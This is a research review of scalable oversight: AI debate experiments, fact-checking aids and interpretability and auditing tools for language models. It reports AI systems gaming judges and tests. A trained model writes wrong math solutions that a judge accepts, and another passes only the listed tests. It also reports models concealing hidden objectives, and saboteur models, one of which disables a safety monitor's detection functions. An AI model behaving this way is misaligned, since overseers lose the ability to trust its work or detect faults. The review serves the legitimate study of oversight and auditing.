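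A reviewer who judges a sentence inaccurate and then sees the AI's verdict of "accurate" has to work out which judgment is wrong. But requiring a first judgment makes people do the full work on every case, including the many where the AI is right, and they may cling to their first answer when they should change it. The DeepMind study showed the AI's report above the sentence from the start, so it didn't test whether a first judgment would have prevented the over-reliance. Shi and colleagues recommend testing first judgments on answers that the AI gets wrong with high confidence, because routing misses those.

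Recchia and colleagues tried to prevent people from settling on the AI's answer too early. They gave 192 online participants difficult questions with two possible answers, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. All participants estimated how likely each answer was, discussed the question with GPT-4 and then estimated again. Before the discussion, half also read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. These arguments improved accuracy where GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall.

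The opposing reports in the DeepMind study had no such benefit, but participants could not question the AI afterwards. Two-sided arguments may help reviewers who can ask the AI follow-up questions, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

Simply telling people to do more research may not help. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues had participants check GPT-4's longer answers online, and gave half the participants a research plan that GPT-4 had written. Overall, the plan did not help. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues link this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits what a person already believes.

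They also went back to the data from the 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which people using a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people alone. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that questioning the model carefully helped. But on the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This doesn't prove that the questioning did harm, because harder questions may have led to longer conversations. Still, the result suggests a simpler explanation for the success: participants may have used their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. That strategy works only when people know things the model doesn't, which becomes rarer as models improve.

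## Debate: two AIs argue and a person decides

Debate is a procedure for judges who know less than the AI. Two AIs argue for opposing answers, and a judge who may be unable to answer the question alone picks a winner. If it works, the judge only has to understand the final point on which the AIs disagree.

### How the procedure works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out a game with five steps:

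1. Both AIs receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
5. One AI's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting a mistake pass.

Developers would use the verdicts to train the AIs. A trained AI could then answer questions without holding a debate each time.

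The case for debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One AI proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. The first AI objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem or compare every possible destination. Each AI has a reason to raise the strongest objection it can find, so an answer that survives their objections is more likely to be good.

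Debate also works in mathematics. Suppose one AI states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can't count them. The AI must also give the count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong, and the second AI points to it. The first AI then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After about 20 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

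Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealized judge that can make only quick checks (those that take polynomial time). Such a judge can settle problems in NP by checking a solution that one AI supplies. With two perfect debaters, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. This class is presumably much larger than NP. The researchers call this an analogy, since people are not algorithms and real AIs don't argue perfectly.

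### Consultancy as the comparison

Researchers test whether the second AI helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of how training chatbots on human approval can go wrong (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023).

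*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. But ordinary chatbots aren't told to defend a wrong answer half the time. If debate beats consultancy, a second AI protects people from an unreliable adviser, but debate may still not beat an assistant that is trying to be accurate.

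### A debate about supersonic flight

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) includes a debate about what the United States did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One AI must argue that the country banned them, constraining an existing market. The other must argue that the country paid for exploratory research and then gave up because such flights weren't viable.

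In the opening round, the first AI cites Concorde, the British-French jet that began carrying passengers in 1976, and a 1973 ban on civil supersonic flights over American territory. The second AI argues that the research never produced a reliable commercial aircraft, and that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

The dispute has narrowed to whether a supersonic airliner ever carried passengers. A judge who remembers Concorde can reject the second AI's story without knowing anything about American aviation policy. But because the researchers told participants not to look anything up, a judge who has never heard of Concorde can rely only on the two AIs' conflicting claims.

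The AI with the true answer also made an argument that was easy to attack. By the dates it gave, the ban came three years before Concorde's passenger service began, so it is hard to see how the market already existed. If the opponent pointed this out in the next round, a judge might reject the true answer because the AI had defended it badly.

### The experiment with 507 people

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs of statements about ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, planets around other stars and mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater spoke three times in about 100 words. The 507 people in the final sample came from an online recruitment site and took part in five versions of the experiment.

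Participants first said what they believed about a general question, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. They then chose between the two specific statements, saw a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The main comparison of debate with consultancy includes 172 participants.

| What people saw | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
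| – began with a true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| – began with a false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| – began with a true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| – began with a false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Accuracy rose by 16.3 percentage points after a debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen people changed a wrong answer to a right one, and four did the reverse. People changed their minds more often after consultancy, but 16 moved to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence still rose by 16 points, compared with 10 after a debate.

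People started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements, because about half of them held a false belief that favored the wrong statement. Carro and colleagues chose this balance so that they could see people move in both directions. The sample was already fairly even, and where it wasn't, they randomly removed people from the larger side.

With such a sample, a debate could raise accuracy towards 50% just by making people doubt a false belief and guess. The rise from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with a false belief is consistent with this. Doubt alone can't explain the rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with a true belief, but that rise is small enough to be due to chance. The final accuracy of 57.6% also has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, by a rough calculation. The experiment therefore shows that debate corrected mistakes, but not that people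 who read a debate did better than guessing.

The consultancy group also had fewer mistakes to correct, because 60% began with a true belief, compared with 51% in the debate group. But consultancy didn't help the people who began with a false belief either.

The data from Carro and colleagues don't support their claim that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which is not clearly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction). The researchers note that people who answered the question under debate scored about the same, at 57.6%. However, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the benefit could still be much smaller for related questions.

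AI judges gained less than people did. When the judges had no implanted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models could already answer many of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain from a debate.

### Several judges voting

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority of several judges might do better than one. Carro and colleagues tested this by assigning people who had seen the same debate to 72 hypothetical groups of three. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the study's best result for human judges. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority, so weighting may make no real difference.

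Voting contributed less to this improvement than the figures suggest. The same people's individual accuracy rose by about 13 points, compared with 19 for the groups. A majority vote amplifies whatever most people think. Judges in these experiments were right slightly less than half the time before the debate, so voting tended to lower the groups' initial accuracy. Most judges were right after the debate, so voting raised the groups' final accuracy.

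Letting judges talk to each other didn't make them more accurate. When people discussed a debate in small online groups, their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. An organization with several judges would do better to collect their votes separately. It could also send the less confident verdicts for further checking, since 74% of judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right, compared with 61% of all judges in the same pool.

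### Earlier experiments and hidden information

People have judged debates more accurately when the debaters could quote from a text the judges couldn't see. Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters read a science-fiction story and argue over the answer to a question about it. The judges saw only the arguments and short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. The judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

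The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to produce that evidence. In debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the most common problem (46% of cases) was that the debater with the right answer used the evidence poorly.

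When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage of debate disappeared. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence and lied badly, so judges caught it easily even when it argued alone. Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by generating many arguments and choosing the most persuasive (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference.

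In these experiments, a debater could win by finding the right sentence in the story, which is different from helping someone reason. Khan and colleagues warn that without confirmed quotes, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested AI judges on other tasks, where no text was hidden from the judge. On those tasks, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer directly.

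In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, and had GPT-4o argue about factual claims using references. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

Much of debate's advantage came from keeping people who were already right from switching to a wrong answer. People who started with the true answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when a consultant argued for a false one. Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies changed people's answers from right to wrong. For skeptics, debate's advantage over consultancy was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

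| Study with human judges | Debaters | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People, hidden story | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4, hidden story | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI, hidden story | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o with references | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, no confirmed evidence | 58% | 49% |

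The tasks differ too much to compare rows. Within rows, debate led by about ten points in every study except the one with GPT-4, although the gap in the last row could be due to chance. One turn per side may not be enough, since the two opposing reports in the fact-checking study described earlier didn't help.

### How far ahead the debaters should be

A debater that knows no more than the judge can't help much. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems, with nothing hidden from the judge. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. This is a fairer form of consultancy, because the AI doesn't have to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

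Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs, mainly because the judge accepted wrong solutions less often (by 7 to 10 points). In these pairs the critic was better than the judge at recognizing a wrong solution, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critique. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't tell whether these conditions or the models' general ability explain the difference. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds had no measurable benefit.

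Debate can probably also fail when the debaters are much stronger than the judge. Carro and colleagues cite earlier results in which debate reduced an AI judge's accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. They suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability is intermediate, but call this tentative because their own experiment didn't vary the gap directly. If they are right, debate that helps with one generation of models could fail with the next.

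### When debaters exploit the judge's errors

Debate rewards whatever convinces the judge. If a judge favors long answers, for example, training will teach the debaters to write long answers, which researchers call judge hacking. Six months after Irving and colleagues proposed debate, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether people could judge debaters more skilled than themselves at persuasion and deception.

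Irving and colleagues reply that the opponent can win by exposing the trick. Khan and colleagues found some support for this. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. But they selected persuasive arguments from existing models and didn't train any model to win. Such training would push models much harder to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

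In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems by convincing a judge, a weaker Gemini model that was not trained, that its solutions were right. When the model trained without an opponent, its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept. When the same model also played a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up as training continued. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

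This worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's objections. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but left the critic less room to explain a real mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. The experiment therefore supports the objection as well as the reply. People's weaknesses also differ from an AI judge's, and none of the human experiments described here used AIs trained to win debates.

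A related problem arises even if the judge makes no errors. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described debates between people in which one side could give a false argument so complicated that the other side couldn't find the flaw in a reasonable time. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it undermines the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. Its example is an AI that defends a claim by saying most published papers support it. Suppose the AI lists two-thirds of the papers as supporting the claim, when no more than half do. Then at least a sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2) are listed falsely, which is at least a quarter of the list. An opponent who checks one listed paper at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false entry. After ten independent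 checks, the chance is at least about 94% (1 − (3/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.94).

If the AI instead argues that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false entry would overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the opponent wins by showing that a single error would overturn the argument. The AI therefore has to use arguments that still hold if they contain a few errors.

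Many arguments, such as a proof with a thousand steps, fail if any one step is wrong. These rules help with such an argument only if the AI can restate it in a form that doesn't depend on every step. Li and colleagues prove that no other rules can do substantially better without further assumptions about how people judge. Their guarantee also depends on a person judging the last small claim correctly, so it doesn't hold if an AI can exploit that person's errors.

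Using several different judges might help with those errors, because a trick that works on one person may fail on another. Carro and colleagues describe theoretical work that supports this idea, but their own voting result doesn't test it because their debaters had not learned to exploit anyone.

### Whether judges learn anything that lasts

Irving and colleagues thought that people might learn to judge debates better, or improve with practice. None of the human experiments described here tested whether judging debates has a lasting effect on unaided judgment. Carro and colleagues showed each person one debate and asked for a final answer soon afterwards. After training, Khan and colleagues stopped telling judges whether they had been right, to limit learning. Michael and colleagues gave judges the right answer after every debate, but measured how well they judged with the debaters' help.

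Judging debates could make people better or worse at judging a single AI. A judge who repeatedly sees one AI expose what the other left out may learn to notice such omissions. But judges may also come to rely on an opponent to find the flaws, and an ordinary chatbot comes without an opponent. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, judges often went wrong because they had to draw out the evidence themselves, and debate gives them little practice at that.

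A direct test would compare people who had spent several weeks judging debates with people who had spent the same time checking single answers. Rahman and colleagues' data might already contain weak evidence. Their participants judged about nine debates each on average and recorded their own answer before each one, so researchers should be able to check whether those first answers improved over successive debates.

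## Interpretability aids: helping people understand the model itself

Fact-checkers, critics and debaters help a person decide whether one answer is right, but knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't help much in predicting the model's next one. For example, in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma model to explain a program containing the function randomNum(10, 2). Gemma usually answered that the function returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. A reviewer who works through the arithmetic can catch this mistake without knowing anything about Gemma.

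When the researchers then renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in one of 30 attempts, down from 26 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. Someone who knows this can predict where else Gemma will go wrong, including in programs nobody has checked. An auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release needs this kind of knowledge, because no one can read every answer the model will give.

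Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it behaves as it does. Researchers now use AI for much of this work, both to examine a model's internal workings and to search through its behavior.

### Looking inside a model and through its behavior

A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then back into words, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. A feature is anything researchers can measure in these numbers, such as the activity of a single unit, called a neuron. Some features correspond to ideas that people recognize. In an interface built by the research organization Transluce, a user asked a Llama model how many r's are in "berry", and it answered zero. The interface showed activity in neurons related to Indian cities and currency (the rupee, written "Rs"). When the user switched those neurons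 off, the model correctly answered two.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is an additional model that breaks activations down into a small number of features from a large dictionary, and these features are often easier to interpret. The features don't come with labels, so researchers have AI models write descriptions of them.

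In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations directly into text, without a dictionary. One copy of the model describes an activation in text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation match the original. They score the match as 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ variance of the activations), which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect match. Their systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

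In one test, Claude had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of its activations at the end of that line already included "rabbit", the word that would end the next one. When the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and altered the activations to match, Claude changed its rhyme about half the time. This is evidence that the description reflected something Claude was using. But the descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might include a king who isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and give less weight to specifics.

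Other aids work only with a model's behavior. An AI agent can leave thousands of pages of records, and a developer may want to know how often the agent flattered users. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, describes Docent, a Transluce tool that turns a vague concern like this into detailed rules for deciding whether a record contains the behavior. Experts can examine and correct the rules.

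Records contain only what has already happened, so researchers also build agents that search for failures. Anthropic's *Petri* has AI agents hold many conversations with a model in invented scenarios. Given 111 starting instructions, the agents drew deception and other harmful behavior out of 14 leading models. Transluce trains its agents by rewarding them for finding situations that produce a specified behavior. In one situation they found, a model encouraged a depressed user to self-harm. Schwettmann notes that this kind of search finds situations in which a model fails but doesn't show how often they arise in real use.

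### The case for specialized explainers

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-founded Transluce, argues that general-purpose chatbots won't be good enough for overseeing AI because they will become better than people at oversight only when AI is better than people in general, which would be too late. He wants assistants that are superhuman only at oversight. He thinks this is feasible because many findings about a model are hard to make but easy to check, so developers can generate large amounts of training data without human labeling. If small specialized models could do the job, organizations that don't build leading models could oversee the companies that do.

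Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, tried this at Transluce on the neurons of a Llama model. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect the passages of text on which a neuron is most active.
2. Have one AI model, the explainer, write many possible descriptions of what those passages have in common.
3. Have another AI model, the simulator, use each description to predict the neuron's activity on passages the explainer hasn't seen.
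4. Score each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the description is useless.
5. Train a new explainer on the descriptions that scored best.

For one neuron, a description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while another that listed word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron was responding to spelling, so the first description, which was based on meaning, was wrong.

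On 100 neurons, the AI's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. This was a clear improvement on 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. The expert, one of the study's authors, wrote about three descriptions per neuron and the AI wrote 25, and each was scored on its best one. The AI's descriptions cost about five cents per neuron, so the team could describe all 458,752 neurons of the type it studied, too many for a human team to do by hand.

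Choi and colleagues also trained a small explainer with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It scored slightly higher than a specially trained version of GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model. This only partly supports Steinhardt's argument, because GPT-4o-mini was OpenAI's budget model and the explainer had learned from descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The experiment shows that a small model can match the model it learned from on a narrow task, but not that oversight can advance independently of general-purpose models.

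A more serious objection is that an explainer trained on a score may learn to raise the score without informing people. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator could learn to respond to wording that means nothing to a human reader. They repeated the comparison using a general-purpose model without special training as the simulator, and the AI's descriptions still scored higher than the expert's (0.38 versus 0.34). This makes it less likely that one simulator's quirks produced the result, but both simulators were AI models. A direct test would have people predict the neurons' activity from the descriptions.

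*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) compared scores from 15 online workers with scores from an AI model. Both scored a model's responses using the same written descriptions of what that model might be aiming for. Across 400 judgments, the correlation between the human and AI scores was 0.497, so one set of scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the other (0.497² ≈ 0.25). Careless workers could explain some of the disagreement, but a description that works for an AI reader may still not work nearly as well for a person.

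### What human auditors have found

A harder test of these aids is whether they help people find something wrong with a model. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask others to find it without telling them what it is. In the best-known game, run in 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue whatever would earn it high scores in training, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the objective.

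Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, which shows that people can do it, but four teams are too few to measure how much interpretability contributed. The game also involved methods that don't require looking inside the model, such as making it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. That message may contain information the model has learned to leave out when answering as an assistant. Researchers can't repeat the game with the same teams and different tools, because the teams now know the answer.

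In January 2026, Anthropic tested a human auditor working with an AI auditor. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and included two others without that training. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. Petri, the AI auditor, held about 2,100 conversations with each of the five versions. Samuel Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which ones were saboteurs.

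Bowman classified all five correctly. The AI auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations had nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but this information was lost when the auditor combined thousands of summaries into one report. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores for harmful or bizarre behavior.

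The human clearly improved on the AI auditor's conclusions, but nobody audited the models without the AI's help, so the test doesn't show how much the AI helped. The task may also have been easier than a real audit, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide. It was harder in another way, because even the two harmless models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. The AI auditor would have caught all three saboteurs if the researchers had compared them with a released model.

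*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto et al., 2026) measured how much AI help improves human auditing. In the study, 71 people tried to make AI shopping assistants fail, both with and without AI help. One AI agent suggested things to try, another pointed out possible failures, and a third drafted the report. On average, 4.0% of the auditors' attempts succeeded without help and 14.2% succeeded with it. Auditors also tried a wider range of approaches with help, although the suggestions sometimes narrowed what they explored next.

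Finding more failures doesn't show that the auditors judged them better. They often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with few changes, even though the researchers had designed the system to leave the final judgment to people. The experiment therefore supports using AI to decide where to look for failures, but gives a reason to be cautious about using it to decide what counts as one.

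### What AI auditors gain from the same tools

Human auditors can play each auditing game only once, so researchers increasingly test tools on AI auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such agent found seven of ten planted behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as flattering every user or favoring Russia's interests. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

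| What the AI auditor could use | Hidden behavior found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus making the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus records of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

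The three most successful tools don't look inside the model. They worked well only when another AI wrote a variety of prompts for the auditor. When the auditor wrote its own prompts, its success rate was about the same as with ordinary chat.

Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. Researchers planted a behavior in these models by training them on documents describing it, and also trained them not to confess to it. With the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger kind, they lowered it by three to four points. The second result is more worrying because a model that is dangerous in practice might hide its behavior well.

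Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good evidence often didn't lead the AI auditor to the right answer. One model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the listed tests. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the inputs and outputs of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and never discovered the cheating. Other tools distracted the auditor. When the researchers changed models' activations to increase honesty, the models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time investigating those faults. Human auditors could make the same mistakes, but *AuditBench* didn't test any.

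Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a better result on the model that Marks and colleagues built. AI auditors found the cause of the model's behavior more often when they could read descriptions of its activations, even without access to its training data. But planted behaviors may be unusually easy to find this way. If researchers train a model to hide a secret word, for example, the word may show up in its activations during unrelated conversations, and an auditor only has to notice that it is out of place.

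Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the tools on behavior that nobody had planted. They had an AI agent find thousands of surprising responses, like Gemma's mistake about random numbers, and investigate each by changing the prompt and rerunning the model. A second AI then read the original conversation and a proposed change, and estimated how likely the change was to affect the behavior. A change counted as having an effect if the behavior's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changed by 15 points or fewer.

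Some of the AI predictors could also use one of three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders and the descriptions developed by Fraser-Taliente's team. None of the tools improved the predictions. This was true for both models under study and all three families of predictor, even after another AI spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools. The finding is more convincing because members of the team had helped build two of the tools.

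The tools changed the predictors' answers but misled the predictors about as much as they helped. The output usually included both the behavior and the part of the prompt that caused it, without connecting the two. The activation descriptions included the causal link for only 0.6% of the prompt changes that affected a behavior.

Defenders of these tools reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test by other means. In one case, an early version of Claude answered an English prompt in Russian. The activation descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to find faulty training data. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published successes, including this one, and found that an AI could have guessed each explanation from an account of the behavior alone, though that is easier to say once the explanation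 is known.

Their experiment also leaves out the cases where people most need these tools. Anyone who can run the model can directly test a change to the prompt, but it is harder to test whether the model suspected it was being evaluated without saying so. Activations might contain evidence of that suspicion, but the lack of an easy test also makes it hard to know how far to trust a tool's answer.

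### Teaching people what a model knows

The auditing experiments measure how well people judge with an aid, but an aid could also teach people something they still know without it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people in this way using AlphaZero, a chess program that became stronger than any human by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its activations that corresponded to plans over several moves, and kept those that were absent from human games and that another AI program could learn from examples.

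In one position, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke its opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop. The advanced pawn leaves the opponent's king exposed, so AlphaZero can later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. A grandmaster who saw this position moved the bishop straight to the square where AlphaZero's bishop ends up, which looks natural but misses the idea. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called its move "clever".

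Four grandmasters each solved puzzles illustrating three or four such ideas, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same ideas without help. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Schut and colleagues report.

| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's move before studying | Matched it after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
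| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four grandmasters improved, one by only a single puzzle. They worked alone in the final phase, so their unaided judgment improved. However, the study had no follow-up test and no comparison group of grandmasters who practiced without AlphaZero's analysis, and the final puzzles may have been easier than the first ones. Answers counted as right if they matched AlphaZero's choice, so the players may have learned its preferences without fully understanding the reasons for them. On another idea, giving up a pawn to gain space, one grandmaster found the right move before studying and missed it afterwards.

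Grandmasters may also be unusually good at working out a general idea from four examples. An ordinary user would probably need an explanation suited to what they already know. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Been Kim, who also worked on the chess study, and colleagues propose that models provide such explanations themselves. Over a long conversation, the model would keep track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and choose its explanations accordingly. For example, if a user said they knew nothing about gravitational waves, the model would take that into account in later explanations. The aim is to give users a more accurate picture of the model.

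*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises two objections to this proposal. Every conversation goes differently, so researchers would struggle to repeat an explanation or compare methods. A model can also give a fluent account of its reasoning that doesn't match what it computed. The proposal depends on the model's honesty too, since a model that tracks a user's misunderstandings could exploit them.

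In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that models have privileged knowledge of their own behavior. They trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect what they did, and the models improved a great deal. But a different model trained on the same records of that behavior predicted it just as well, so the models seem to have learned from the records as any outside observer would. The researchers also trained models to write explanations of their behavior. These explanations helped weaker AI predictors but misled stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

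### When people only feel that they understand

A clear explanation of a model may make people more confident without making them better informed. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at visualizations of how an AI system had reached its decisions, with and without a written explanation by a language model. They rated both their understanding of the system and their trust in it higher with the text. Almost all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in felt understanding. These self-ratings can't show whether anyone understood the system better.

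*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people's sense of understanding an AI with how accurately they judged its answers. Participants saw an AI's answer with one of several kinds of explanation and rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached the answer. They rated explanations that the researchers had generated separately from the AI's reasoning highest and the AI's own reasoning text lowest, finding the latter helpful only 56.5% of the time. Explanations that were more effective at convincing people that an answer was right also made them worse at noticing wrong answers.

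People can read a model's reasoning text and still misunderstand how the model reached its answer. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read such text and tried to identify which steps had influenced which others. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Even when a large majority chose the same answer, it was right only 40% of the time, so auditors who read the same record and reach the same conclusion may all be wrong.

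An explanation method can score better on an automatic measure of correctness without helping people predict what a model will do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used artificial explanations that marked which parts of the input had influenced a model, so that researchers could control how many marks were right. When the explanations were 55% or 70% correct, people predicted the model's behavior little better than chance. Even when the explanations were fully correct, only some participants predicted it well.

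Steinhardt proposes measuring an oversight assistant by whether people who have used it can answer probing questions about the overseen system. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) offers a way to measure this. Participants see a question and a model's answer, and predict its answer to a related question. They then read the model's explanation and predict again. The researchers tell them to predict what the model will answer, even if they think that answer is wrong. Otherwise, someone who knows the subject could score well without understanding the model.

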